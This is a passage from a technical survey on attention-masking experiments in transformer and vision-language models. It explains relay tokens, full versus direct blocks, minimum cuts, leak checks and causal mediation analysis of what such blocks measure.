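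The letter also reaches the colon by two routes. The tokens in between receive the pointer too, and some of them use it to read the letter from the picture. If no head at the colon can attend to the picture, the model can still take the letter from those tokens.

A longer version of the task has a third such pair. The strip has six panels, the shape appears in four of them, and the model lists the letters separated by commas. At each comma it has to keep track of its place to choose the next panel. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* traces this to the comma's own vector. The researchers took that vector from a run that had already written one letter and copied it to the colon in a run that had written none. When they did this at layer 20, the second run skipped its first matching panel in 91.0% of cases, although it had not yet written that panel's letter.

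They then tested whether the comma holds the number of letters written or a place in the picture. In the first run, the model had written two letters, the last from panel 4. In the second run, the picture had matching shapes in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. A count of two would have led the model to panel 3, the third match, but at layer 20 it went to panel 6, the first match after panel 4, in 98.4% of cases.

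The comma depends on the letter just before it. When the comma could not attend to that letter, the model repeated the letter in 67.8% of cases. Blocking the comma's attention to the colon instead left 99.8% of the answers unchanged. The effect was similar on ordinary photographs, where the model repeated the object it had just named in 79.6% of cases when the comma could not attend to that object.

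In this task the final token is a comma, and information from the picture can reach it by two routes. While processing the last written letter, the model looks up the panel that letter came from and passes the location on to the comma. The model can also look up the letter in the picture directly while processing the comma. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed the same when the researchers blocked one route or both.

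| Hidden content | Hidden from the final token | Hidden from the relay tokens | Hidden from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word for the shape | 99.7% | 90.6% | 25.3% |
| the picture, when giving one letter | 98.5% | 96.4% | 2.6% |
| the picture, when continuing a list | 98.6% | 91.4% | 18.2% |

For the 2.6% result, the researchers blocked only the gaze heads at the colon, not every head there. Oddly, blocking only the gaze heads, with the relays open, left 88.2% of the answers unchanged, fewer than the 98.5% after blocking every head.

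Blocking one route at a time greatly understates the influence the two routes carry together. For the word, blocking one route causes a loss of 0.3 points, blocking the other 9.4, and blocking both 74.7. Adding the two single losses would put the word's influence at only 9.7 points. For the same reason, the 3% in the study with distractors measures what the model loses without the direct edges while the relays still work, not the direct edges' full capacity.

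Apart from the 79.6% for ordinary photographs, these percentages come from artificial pictures and a task with a very short prompt. The heads that form, fetch and follow the pointer appear in Qwen3-VL models of every size from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The record of the last panel was clean only in the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models.

### Names, labels and markers in text-only models

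Text-only models also gather information at particular tokens. Geva and colleagues found this at the last token of names such as "Beats Music". *Deneb-Vritra* cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which label words collect information in the shallow layers and supply it to the prediction in the deep layers.

The model can also compute something new at a relay before passing it on. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer "Yoko Ono", a model first has to identify the song's performer, John Lennon, whose name is not in the prompt. The researchers tested six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They copied vectors into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what each vector represents, and checked which names the model produced.

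On questions that the models answered correctly, the intermediate name could be decoded from the last token of the song title in 46–75% of cases. On average, it first appeared between layers 5 and 9 in the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers, and at layer 27 of 80 in the largest. The final answer appeared at the last token of the prompt several layers later. In this example, the model has combined "performer" with the song title at the title's last token to get "John Lennon". Blocking the final token's direct attention to "performer" would leave that result available to the final token.

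Biran and colleagues then blocked the final token from attending to the title's last token, seven layers at a time. They also decoded the intermediate name at the final token in two ways. At least one of the three methods showed signs of the transfer in 78–97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. These percentages are upper limits for the block alone.

A relay may also hold the right information too late for the remaining layers to use it. The evidence comes from questions the model got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. The researchers took the vector at the title's last token from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue. For 32–66% of these questions, depending on the model, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. They tried many combinations and counted any success, so this shows what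 is possible and is not a practical fix.

Some models rely less on relays. *Deneb-Vritra* examines Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among written options. A marker token precedes each option's short name and description, and the model computes a score at each marker. Laya is an encoder, so tokens can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, which creates more possible routes than in an ordinary language model.

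The researchers moved each name to another option's description and counted how often the model followed the name instead of the description. A fine-tuned version of the model did so on 66.9% of 320 questions. The figure fell to 16.2% when the markers could not attend to their own option's name in layers 14 to 17, and to below 6% when this was blocked in all 28 layers. Blocking the descriptions from attending to the names in every layer did not reduce the effect (71.6%), although the descriptions could have served as relays because they are right beside the names and the markers also attend to them.

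Patching gave the same result. The researchers copied vectors from a run with the original names into the run with the swapped names. Copying the vectors at the names largely restored the right choice up to layer 15, and copying those at the markers did so from layer 16 on. Copying those at the descriptions, the question or the text the question referred to made almost no difference in any layer, so information about the name went directly from its own tokens to the marker.

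One reason may be that the marker stands directly in front of the name and the model reads its score there, so training can shape the direct edge for this purpose. The effect was smaller in the original version of Laya, before this fine-tuning, where the best four-layer block only lowered the figure from 54.1% to 28.1%. The questions were also synthetic, and the results cover only this architecture.

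Laya also shows that attention weights are a poor way to find relays. In the middle layers, an average of 27.4% of the markers' attention went to the question, but blocking that attention in any four layers changed the rate of following the name by at most 2.8 points. Across the model's 448 heads, a head's attention to the name had no correlation with how much disabling that head changed the model's preference for the name.

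## Which edges must be cut to isolate a span?

Attention weights do not reliably show which tokens are relays. To remove all of a span's influence, an experimenter can instead hide the span from every position outside it, in every layer. This *full block* closes the direct edges and every indirect route, so the experimenter does not need to find the routes first.

### The full block step by step

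1. List the positions that belong to the span.
2. Take the model's usual mask M for each layer.
3. Set Mᵢⱼ to −∞ for every position i outside the span and every position j inside it, in every head of every layer.
4. Run the model with these masks, and apply the same rule to every token that it generates afterwards.

The span's own tokens can still attend to each other and to the text before them. A causal mask already stops earlier tokens from attending to the span, so only the edges from later tokens need to be cut. If a three-token span takes up positions 11 to 13 of a 100-token prompt, each of the 87 tokens after it loses three edges. This full block cuts 261 edges per layer, or 12,528 in a 48-layer model, which is about 5% of all the edges. A direct block, which stops only one later token from attending to the span, cuts 144.

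### Why nothing from the span gets out

The proof compares two prompts of equal length that differ only inside the span, such as "My friend is Einstein" and the same sentence with another name that has the same number of tokens. The same model processes both prompts with the same full block. The claim is that after every layer, each position outside the span has the same vector in both runs.

This is true before the first layer, because a starting vector depends only on the token and its position, and the prompts agree on both outside the span. Suppose it is true after some layer. In the next layer, a position outside the span computes its query from its own vector and reads keys and values only from positions outside the span, so all of these are the same in both runs. The blocked scores contribute nothing to the softmax, so the attention output is the same too. The feed-forward part and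 the normalisation steps handle each position separately, so the vector still matches at the end of the layer. The same argument applies to every layer, so the prediction at the final token is the same in both runs.

This argument doesn't depend on the learned parameters, so it holds for any standard transformer, trained or not. But it requires blocking the scores before the softmax, because a full block that set the weights to zero afterwards, as He and colleagues do, would still let information through.

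Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, proves a general version that covers any pattern of masks, including masks that differ from layer to layer. For each position t, it collects the set R of input positions that could have affected t so far:

R₀(t) = {t}

Rₗ₊₁(t) = Rₗ(t) together with Rₗ(s) for every position s that t may read in layer l + 1

If two inputs agree at every position in Rₗ(t), the vector at t is the same for both after layer l. A mask therefore isolates the span if no span position is in the final token's set after the last layer. This is the same reachability as in the table, traced back from the final token. Yang applies the rule to models that divide a text into fixed blocks and let each token read only within its own block. If every layer uses the same division, information cannot cross a block boundary, even between neighbouring tokens, however many layers the model has.

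### What smaller blocks leave open

The table lists other ways to choose which edges to cut in a causal model where some relay tokens lie between the span and the final token.

| Edges cut | What remains |
|---|---|
| span to final token, every layer | the routes through the relays |
| span to relays, every layer | the direct edges |
| relays to final token, every layer | the direct edges |
| span and relays to final token, every layer | no route from the span, but the final token also loses the relays' own content |
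| span to all later positions, in a window of layers | whatever left the span before the window, and every route that starts after it |
| span to all later positions, every layer | no route |

Hiding the relays from the final token blocks more than the span's influence. In "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?", the relays are the words of the question. If the final token cannot attend to them, it loses access to the question as well as any information they carry about Einstein.

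Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, made an early choice about which edges to cut. They trained a six-layer transformer to find a path through a small tree. When the path is too long to trace at the final token alone, the model computes parts of it at other positions, such as commas, whose own content it does not need. The model then gathers these parts at the final token. To find which positions mattered, the researchers blocked the final token's attention to them in the last two layers.

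Blocking two layers closes more routes than blocking one, but the final token could still read those positions in layers 1 to 4, or another token could collect part of their information in layer 5 and pass it on in layer 6. In a separate experiment that supports the choice of layers, the researchers replaced the vectors at these positions after layer 4 with vectors from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps and a large effect on paths of more than five. A change made after layer 4 can reach the final token only in layers 5 and 6, so at least part of the transfer happens there.

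More recent studies often block attention in all layers first, then in fewer. *VLA-Trace* first cuts a connection in every layer to measure whether the model depends on it. It then repeats the cut in single layers and in windows of three, five and seven layers to find where the model uses the connection most.

### The smallest cut that works

The full block cuts a few edges unnecessarily. To find them, we can draw the model as a graph with one node for each position at each layer. Attention edges lead from one layer to the next, and the residual stream links each position to itself in the next layer. We can cut attention edges but not the residual stream. A *minimum cut* is the smallest set of attention edges whose removal leaves no path from the span's input to the final token's output.

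With one span token, one relay, one final token and two layers, there are three ways through:

- from the span to the final token in layer 1;
- from the span to the final token in layer 2;
- from the span to the relay in layer 1, and from the relay to the final token in layer 2.

Both direct edges must be cut, because each is a complete route by itself. The route through the relay needs one more cut, at either of its two edges, so three cuts are enough. The full block also cuts the edge from the span to the relay in layer 2. This fourth cut is unnecessary, because there is no later layer in which that information could move from the relay to the final token.

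The same holds at any depth, so relays need no cut in the last layer unless the experiment also uses the predictions at the relay positions. An experiment that averages the model's errors over the whole text does this, for example.

For a span of k tokens, r relays and L layers, the counts are:

| Block | Edges cut | With k = 3, r = 10, L = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| full block | kL(r + 1) | 1,188 |
| full block without the relays' last layer | kL + kr(L − 1) | 1,158 |
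| minimum cut | kL + r(L − 1) | 458 |

The minimum cut is much smaller because each relay has three edges from the span in every layer but only one to the final token. This cut stops the final token from attending to the span in every layer and to the relays from layer 2 onwards. The final token can still attend to the relays in layer 1 because they don't yet contain any information from the span.

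No smaller set would work. Each of the kL direct edges is a complete route. For each relay and each layer from the second on, another route enters the relay in the previous layer and leaves it in that one. These r(L − 1) routes share no attention edges with each other or with the direct routes, so blocking each one requires at least one more cut.

The minimum cut, however, is a poor choice for an experiment. It minimizes the number of edges cut regardless of what they carry, and from layer 2 onwards it stops the final token from attending to anything between the span and itself. If we rule out cutting edges from relays to the final token, the smallest solution is the full block, except that relays can still attend to the span in the last layer. In the example, this needs only 30 fewer cuts than the full block's 1,188, and using the same mask in every layer is simpler to program and check.

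### When the model writes more text

Each generated token adds a position after the span. This position can read the span's keys and values in the KV cache and relay what it reads to later positions, so the mask must cover it too. For a three-token span, a 200-token reply needs up to 600 more cuts per layer. If the mask covers only the prompt, the model still predicts the first token of its reply without the span, but it predicts the second at the position of the first, which can read the span directly.

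If the full block applies from the start, the proof extends to the whole reply. The two runs give the same probabilities for the first word. If the model always takes the most likely word, or if both runs use the same random numbers, both runs choose the same word and feed it back in. The next position then starts from the same vector in both runs, and the same reasoning applies to each later word.

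Text the model wrote before the block began can still carry information about the span. Suppose the model has read Einstein's name and written "He was a physicist". If the experimenter then hides the name, the word "physicist" is still in the input. Its starting vector comes from the model's vocabulary table, not from attention to the name, so cutting the span's edges does not remove it. The experimenter has to make the model generate the text again with the block in place, or supply the same fixed text whatever the span contains.

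*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately starts blocking attention to the instruction only when the answer begins. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer should follow from that reasoning rather than directly from the instruction. The reasoning tokens attend to the instruction as usual. The answer tokens cannot attend to it in any layer or head, but they can attend to the reasoning and to earlier answer tokens.

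The instruction can still affect the answer through the words of the reasoning and through the vectors at those words, which the model computed while it could attend to the instruction. Wang and colleagues count both as influence through the reasoning, but a human reader can see only the words. If a model determined its answer while writing the first line, those vectors could carry the answer whatever the text says. The mask alone therefore cannot establish that the written reasoning supports the answer, so the researchers test this separately by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

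The researchers also considered deleting the instruction and letting the model answer from the reasoning alone. The model then has to compute new vectors for the reasoning without the instruction, so only the words of the reasoning can carry information from the instruction. Masking gave better accuracy than deletion, and by their measures the answers depended more on the reasoning.

### Relays in front of the span

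Under a causal mask, relays always come after the span. Some models allow attention in both directions within part of the input, so a token before the span can also attend to the span and pass its information on.

*VLA-Trace* shows how much this can matter in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The image tokens come first, but image and instruction tokens can attend to each other. Later action tokens produce the robot's movements. The researchers cut connections in all layers and measured how often the robot completed its task in four sets of simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per set.

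| Connection cut | Goal | Spatial | Object | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| instruction to action tokens | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| between instruction and pictures | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| both | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |

The Goal tasks are the clearest case because all ten take place in the same scene, so a robot without the instruction would choose the right task about one time in ten. Hiding the instruction from the action tokens does not affect success, but blocking attention in both directions between the instruction and the picture tokens reduces success almost to chance. The picture tokens evidently relay the instruction to the action tokens, even though the pictures come before the instruction. A search for relays only among tokens after the instruction would therefore miss them.

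In the Spatial and Object sets, the robot often succeeds even with both connections cut, probably because it can infer the task from the scene. On LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks, cutting both connections hurts performance less than cutting only one. A partial block can evidently disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with missing information.

Even the last row may not be a complete block, because the newline token after the instruction can attend to it. The study counts this token as part of the prompt's structure, not the instruction. To isolate the instruction, the mask would also have to block the newline from attending to it, or block the action tokens from attending to the newline.

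*LEAP* (2026), a method for diffusion language models, includes a mask designed to deal with this problem. These models fill in many positions of a text in parallel and use attention in both directions. The method adds candidate words for the open positions to the input. It also adds a copy of each open position, to test how the prediction there changes when the model can attend to candidates for the other positions. The copy must not receive any information about the candidates for its own position.

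Stopping the copy from reading its own candidates would not be enough, because it could learn about them from other tokens that had read them. The mask therefore lets each candidate read only the original text and itself, and lets the original text read only itself. The copy may read the original text, itself and the other positions' candidates, since none of these can read its own candidates. It may not read the other copies, because they have read its candidates. In Yang's terms, a position's own candidates never enter its copy's set R, no matter how many layers the model has.

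Picture models provide direct evidence that early tokens use later ones. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) trained models that differed only in whether picture tokens could read each other in both directions. They then measured how accurately they could decode from each token what its patch of the picture shows. Two-way attention raised accuracy by 14.35 percentage points for the first patch, which cannot read any other part of the picture under causal attention. The gain shrank for later patches.

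### Routes that an attention mask does not cover

Wu and colleagues also ran a knockout on pictures in which their causal model confused two classes, such as ceiling and sky. They hid every patch that the model had assigned to one of these classes from all the picture tokens, in every layer of the language model. This blocks every route from those patches to the picture tokens within the language model, because the text comes after the picture and cannot pass anything back to it.

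Before the picture reaches the language model, it passes through a separate vision encoder, in which all the patches can attend to each other. A patch of wall may therefore carry some information about the ceiling next to it into the language model, and the mask does not remove that information. This does not undermine the researchers' conclusion, because they wanted to know whether attention *within the language model* corrects errors. Hiding the wrongly labelled patches led to faster correction, and hiding the correctly labelled ones left more errors in place. To remove all information about the hidden patches, an experimenter would have to start the block in the encoder or change the patches in the picture itself.

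A less obvious gap in the same experiment is that the researchers chose which patches to hide by the labels the model gave them, so a different picture would lead to a different mask. The content the mask is meant to hide therefore affects which tokens a patch can attend to. The proof rules this out by using the same mask for both prompts.

The span's length also carries information, because a longer span gives all later tokens higher position numbers. In many current models, attention depends on the distance between two tokens, and a longer span increases the distance between the text before it and the text after it. A full block leaves these differences in place, as in the study with distractor pictures. The proof covers only changes that keep the span's length the same. To remove the effect of length, the experimenter can keep all spans equally long or number the later tokens as if the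 span were not there.

The proof also assumes that only attention connects positions. This is false for some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks and limit how many tokens each network accepts. A token in the span can take a place that another token would have had, and no attention mask prevents this.

Mamba models have no attention to mask. In each layer, a convolution first mixes every token with the three tokens before it, and a running state then carries the result forward. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried to cut the connection between one token and a later one. The step that updates the running state is linear, so they could calculate exactly how much of the earlier token's convolved vector was left at the later token and subtract it. The model could often still use information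 from the earlier token, because the next three tokens had also absorbed part of it through the convolution and passed that part on. This share is hard to calculate and subtract because a nonlinear function follows the convolution.

The researchers therefore stopped the token from sending information to any later position. They replaced the vector it feeds into the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, so what later tokens receive from it no longer depends on its content. Within one layer, this has the same effect as a full block. However, they applied it in windows of ten layers, so information could still leave the token in the other layers. They also note that cutting all the outgoing connections at once changes the tokens in between, so the results do not show what the last token gets directly from the blocked token.

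*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* argues that blocking single connections is feasible. It treats the running state as attention, with a table of weights between pairs of tokens, and sets individual entries to zero in windows of nine layers. Hiding the subject from the last token in this way lowered the probability of the correct answer.

The two studies are compatible, because a drop shows that the deleted entries mattered but not that they were the only connection between the two tokens. The later study states that its method cannot explain the role of the convolution, which it treats as an operation within a single token. Deleting one entry can therefore help locate a flow of information in Mamba, but it does not isolate a token.

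### How to test a block for leaks

Even if a mask is planned correctly, the code may implement it wrongly, for example by failing to apply it in one layer. Three checks catch most of these errors, and none requires knowing how the model solves its task.

1. **Compute reachability.** Take the masks that the program actually passes to each layer and work out which inputs can reach the final token. No span position should be among them.
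2. **Swap the span.** Replace its tokens with the same number of other tokens, keep everything else fixed and compare the final token's scores for the whole vocabulary. They should agree to numerical precision.
3. **Compute the gradient.** Measure how the final scores respond to tiny changes in the span's starting vectors. The result should be zero.

In the example with three positions and two layers, changing the span's starting value from 1 to 5 changes the final position's value from 0.25 to 1.25 under a direct block, but leaves it at 0 under a full block. The gradient is 0.25 under the direct block and 0 under the full block.

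Swapping token IDs is safer than editing the text, because a new word can change how the tokenizer splits its neighbours. Comparing only the top answer can miss a leak that changes the scores but not which word ranks first. Without the block, the same swap should clearly change the scores. If it does not, the test could not have detected a leak. Running the same prompt twice shows how much the scores vary from rounding alone.

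The gradient covers small changes in every direction at once, but only around one input. It can be zero where an open route happens to have no effect, so it does not replace the swap. It can also be zero if the program took the span's keys and values from a stored cache without tracking gradients, in which case the test would miss a leak through them. Running the whole prompt through the model in a single pass avoids this problem.

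Many programs mask scores by adding a large negative number instead of −∞. This normally works, because the exponential of such a number rounds to zero. But if a mask leaves a position with nothing to read, the same number is added to every score in its row. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the number cancels out and the position reads the blocked tokens almost as if there were no mask. This does not happen in a full block, because every position outside the span can still read itself, but it can happen with a stricter mask that also stops tokens from reading themselves.

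Yang ran a version of the swap test on a trained model with about 200 million parameters. All 20 of its layers used the same fixed blocks of 128 tokens. The model had to pick which of four candidate tokens had appeared earlier in the text. Each question came in four versions, each with a different candidate as the correct answer. A model that cannot read the source has to give the same answer to all four, so it gets exactly one right.

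In 1,280 of the groups, the source was in a block that the model could not reach from the answer's position. Accuracy in these groups was exactly 25%, and changing the source altered the log-probability of the correct answer by less than 0.00000001 on average. Accuracy across all 1,680 groups was 35.83%, which implies about 70% in the 400 groups where the model could reach the source. The test could therefore detect the source's influence wherever a route was open.

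## What does the result of a block tell us?

Even a block without leaks gives only a number, such as a drop in accuracy from 98% to 95%. The meaning of that number depends on which edges the experimenter cut and what the model could still read. Statisticians faced the same problem when studying how a treatment helps a patient, and their terms also apply to attention blocks.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

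Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, and aspirin may make the drug more or less effective. The drug can therefore influence recovery directly and also through the aspirin, which is called the *mediator*. Pearl distinguishes four quantities:

- The *total effect* is the change in recovery when patients take the drug, together with whatever aspirin it leads them to take.
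- The *controlled direct effect* is the change due to the drug when the experimenter sets everyone's aspirin intake to the same level.
- The *natural direct effect* is the change due to the drug when patients take only as much aspirin as they would without it.
- The *natural indirect effect* is the change when patients go without the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

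In a transformer, the span corresponds to the drug, the relays to the aspirin and the prediction to recovery. Let Y(d, r) be the model's accuracy, or any other measure of its output, where d is 1 if the final token can read the span directly and 0 if not, and r is 1 if the relays can read it and 0 if not. Four runs on the same prompts cover every case. Y(1, 1) comes from the normal run, Y(0, 1) from a direct block, Y(1, 0) from hiding the span from the relays alone, and Y(0, 0) from the full block.

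| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | total effect |
| Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | direct effect while the relays hold the span's content |
| Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | direct effect while the relays hold none of it |
| Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) | indirect effect while the direct edges are open |
| Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | indirect effect while the direct edges are closed |

Pearl measures natural effects against the untreated patient, which corresponds to the full block. The natural direct effect is therefore Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), and the natural indirect effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). The loss under an ordinary direct block, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), is a different quantity because it is measured with the relays working.

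As *Causal mediation analysis* (2021) explains, there are two ways to split the total effect:

total = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

total = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

Each line blocks one route first and then the other, so the two parts always add up to the total. Experimenters often compare each single block with the normal run instead, and the two losses measured that way may not add up to the total.

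The natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because, as Pearl notes, researchers would have to test the same people both with and without the treatment. This problem doesn't arise with a model, because an experimenter can run it on the same prompt under all four masks.

Another of Pearl's examples resembles a direct block. In it, the law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's sex, and nothing else in the application reveals it. Any remaining preference for men or women must come from differences in their qualifications. Similarly, a direct block stops the final token from attending to the span, so any influence the span still has must come through the relays.

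Pearl also points out that switching off a causal path differs from fixing a variable. If a drug causes headaches, removing that side effect does not remove all headaches, because people get them for other reasons. Similarly, hiding the span from the relays is not the same as hiding the relays from the final token.

A block compares a readable span with an unreadable one. To compare two contents, such as Einstein's name and Newton's, an experimenter can replace one with the other in the prompt and measure the total effect of the change. This effect can be small even when a full block has a large effect, for example if the output depends only on the friend being a physicist.

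### When two routes carry the same fact

Suppose a model chooses among four answers and always gets the right one in a normal run. If nothing from the span reaches the final token, the model guesses and scores 25%. The table shows three ways its two routes might work together.

| Accuracy | Either route is enough | Each route adds something | Both routes are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| no block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
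| direct block | 100% | 70% | 25% |
| span hidden from relays only | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| full block | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| sum of the two single losses | 0 points | 75 points | 150 points |
| total effect | 75 points | 75 points | 75 points |

Cutting both routes has the same effect in all three cases, but the losses from cutting each route alone add up to that effect only when each route makes its own contribution. If both routes carry the same fact, cutting one changes nothing, and accuracy falls to chance only when both are cut.

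Pearl describes a patient for whom both routes are necessary. The patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone doesn't help, the natural indirect effect is also zero, yet the total effect is a full recovery. The same can happen in a transformer when the relays direct the final token's attention to the span, as He and colleagues found in some of their prompts.

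In the panel task from *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, either the direct route or the route through the relays was nearly enough on its own. The direct effect of the word for the shape was 0.3 points when the relays could read the word and 65.3 points when they could not. Both figures are correct, so describing the direct effect as small is incomplete without specifying whether the relays could read the word.

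These figures also don't show which route the model normally uses. Blocking a route shows whether the model needs it while the others stay open. The final token might receive the word through its direct edge in every normal run, and through the relays only when the experimenter closes that edge.

### Which conclusions does each block support?

Some researchers want to isolate the final token's direct reading of a span, so they leave the relays open on purpose. Abhinandan and colleagues explain in an appendix that their direct block does not measure the answer's total access to the question. They base their conclusion on a comparison of two prompts, one with the question before the picture and one with it after. Cutting the direct edges from the question lowered accuracy only when the question came after the picture, and the difference between the two effects is statistically significant (p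 ≈ 0.006).

The null result for the early question is still ambiguous, because the picture's tokens may have relayed the question's information. But Abhinandan and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on a block. When they put the question both before and after the picture, the share of four-item groups that the model answered entirely correctly rose from 0.270 to 0.350. Adding as many as 120 meaningless tokens did not help, and a short cue in place of the second question raised the score only to 0.292. The model evidently made poor use of a question that appeared only before the picture, whichever route the information took.

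Other researchers want to know whether a span affects the output at all, for instance whether a model used a leaked answer or whether an irrelevant document influenced its advice. For them, an open relay is a flaw because the model could use the leaked answer without attending to it directly from the final token.

It is easy to define one of these quantities and measure the other. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, estimate how much one speaker's messages help a language model predict another speaker's next message. Their formula compares the probability of the next message given the whole conversation with its probability given everything except the first speaker's messages. The second probability requires a full block. But their mask only stops the tokens of the next message from attending to the first speaker's recent messages. All the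 messages in between can still attend to them.

Goodall and colleagues present this as a way to isolate the direct flow between speakers, and mention that information might leak through other speakers. But all three of their dialogue experiments use two-person conversations, where the relays include the second speaker's own earlier replies. Those replies attend to the first speaker's messages in every layer. The results therefore measure direct effects with informed relays, and probably understate how much the first speaker's messages contribute.

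| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| direct block changes the output | the final token uses its direct edges to the span | how much the relays carry |
| direct block changes nothing | the final token can do without those edges | whether the span matters |
| full block changes the output | the output depends on the span, if controls rule out other damage | which route the information takes |
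| full block changes nothing | the model does not need the span for this output | whether it reads the span and also finds the same information elsewhere |

Even with a full block, a null result can be unreliable for other reasons. Accuracy can stay the same while the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A span can also help with some questions and mislead the model on others, so the gains and losses cancel in the average. Huynh and colleagues avoid this cancellation by counting answers that become right separately from those that become wrong.

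Blocking each route separately is useful but does not replace blocking them all at once. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), which examines models that answer questions about sound recordings, describes separate blocks for the edges from recording to prompt, recording to answer, and prompt to answer. If the recording's content reaches the answer both directly and through the prompt, each of these blocks may have little effect on its own. Only blocking both routes together would reveal the recording's importance.

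### What a wider block costs

A full block directly changes the attention of every later position, while a direct block does this to only one. A full block is therefore more likely to disturb the model in ways unrelated to the missing information.

Blocking a span disturbs the model in part because the softmax gives extra weight to the tokens that remain readable. The effect is slight if a head gave the span 5% of its attention, but if the head gave it 60%, the other weights grow to two and a half times their normal size. The disturbance can be worse if the span includes the first position, where many heads put most of their attention when no other token is relevant.

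Ordinary training also doesn't include such a mask, so a full block can produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training, and later layers may handle them badly. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* calls the intervention "not ecological" for this reason and acknowledges that any change in probability could come from the intervention itself. The effects in that study are concentrated in certain layers, which suggests that the loss of specific information caused them, because general damage would probably be more evenly spread.

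### Hiding one step of a long argument

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers would like to know which steps matter. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 48-layer reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they stopped all later tokens from attending to it, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions in each later sentence changed.

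This is a full block, but Bogdan and colleagues call the result a *direct* effect. Both descriptions make sense because the mediator here is the written text. The block removes the hidden sentence's influence on the vectors at later tokens, but leaves the words of the solution unchanged, including those the model wrote because of that sentence.

In one solution, the model converts a number to decimal. One sentence completes the addition and gets 419,430, the next repeats this result, and a few lines later the model takes the logarithm of it. If an experimenter blocks attention to the first sentence, the model can still read the result in the second. So if the block changed the logarithm step only slightly, that would not show that the addition was unnecessary.

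To estimate the total effect, the researchers let the model write the rest of the solution 100 times with the sentence included and 100 times from the point just before it. They kept solutions from the second set only if the new sentence at that point had a different meaning. The total and direct effects were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less text in between to carry an indirect effect.

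We would not expect a perfect correlation, because the methods measure different effects and the repeated solutions vary by chance. But a correlation of 0.20 is also compatible with considerable distortion by the mask. Bogdan and colleagues list such distortion as a limitation, since the block makes the model process information unlike its training data. They also note that several earlier steps may each be sufficient for a later one.

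Removing more than one step at a time can reveal such substitutes. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which deletes parts of the prompt or the reasoning and measures how the log-probability of each later part changes. It then fits a linear model that scores each part's contribution to each later part. The standard version deletes one part at a time. A version with twice as many runs also deletes randomly chosen pairs.

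Suppose two sentences contain the same number, and a later sentence has a log-probability of −1 if at least one of them is present and −6 if both are missing. If we delete only one at a time, each gets a score of 0. If we add a run that deletes both, the best-fitting linear model gives each a score of 2.5. The scores now add up to the total effect of 5, but they don't show that either sentence alone is enough. The model also fits poorly. With both sentences present, it predicts a log-probability of 0.25, but a log-probability cannot be above 0. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations can express only limited relationships.

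The larger version of AttriCoT performed only slightly better than the standard one, possibly because it tests only as many pairs as there are parts. In a text with 150 parts, it tests 150 of the 11,175 pairs, so any particular pair has about a 1.3% chance of being tested.

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with an adapted version of the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors*. They deleted the parts that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of later parts fell. The standard version of AttriCoT did better in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. However, the test uses deletion and log-probability, as AttriCoT does, so it favours AttriCoT and does not show that deletion is generally better than masking.

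A faster method, which sets attention to part of the input to zero in a single layer, scored at most about half as high as AttriCoT. Leaks through the other layers could explain this, but the method also skips most of the later layers to save time, which probably made it less accurate too.

### Masking a span or deleting it

Deleting the span closes every route from it, as a full block does, and leaves the model with an ordinary, shorter text. It also moves the later tokens closer to the text before the span. In a conversation, it can leave a reply to a question that is no longer there.

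Goodall and colleagues compared masking and deletion on 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises. They estimated how much the premises helped Llama 3.2 predict the claim, relative to a baseline in which the claim's tokens could attend to neither premise. The table shows the improvement in bits per token.

| Premises available to the claim | Others deleted | Others masked |
|---|---|---|
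| first only | 0.84 | 6.68 |
| second only | 0.82 | 6.51 |
| both | 1.34 | 6.74 |

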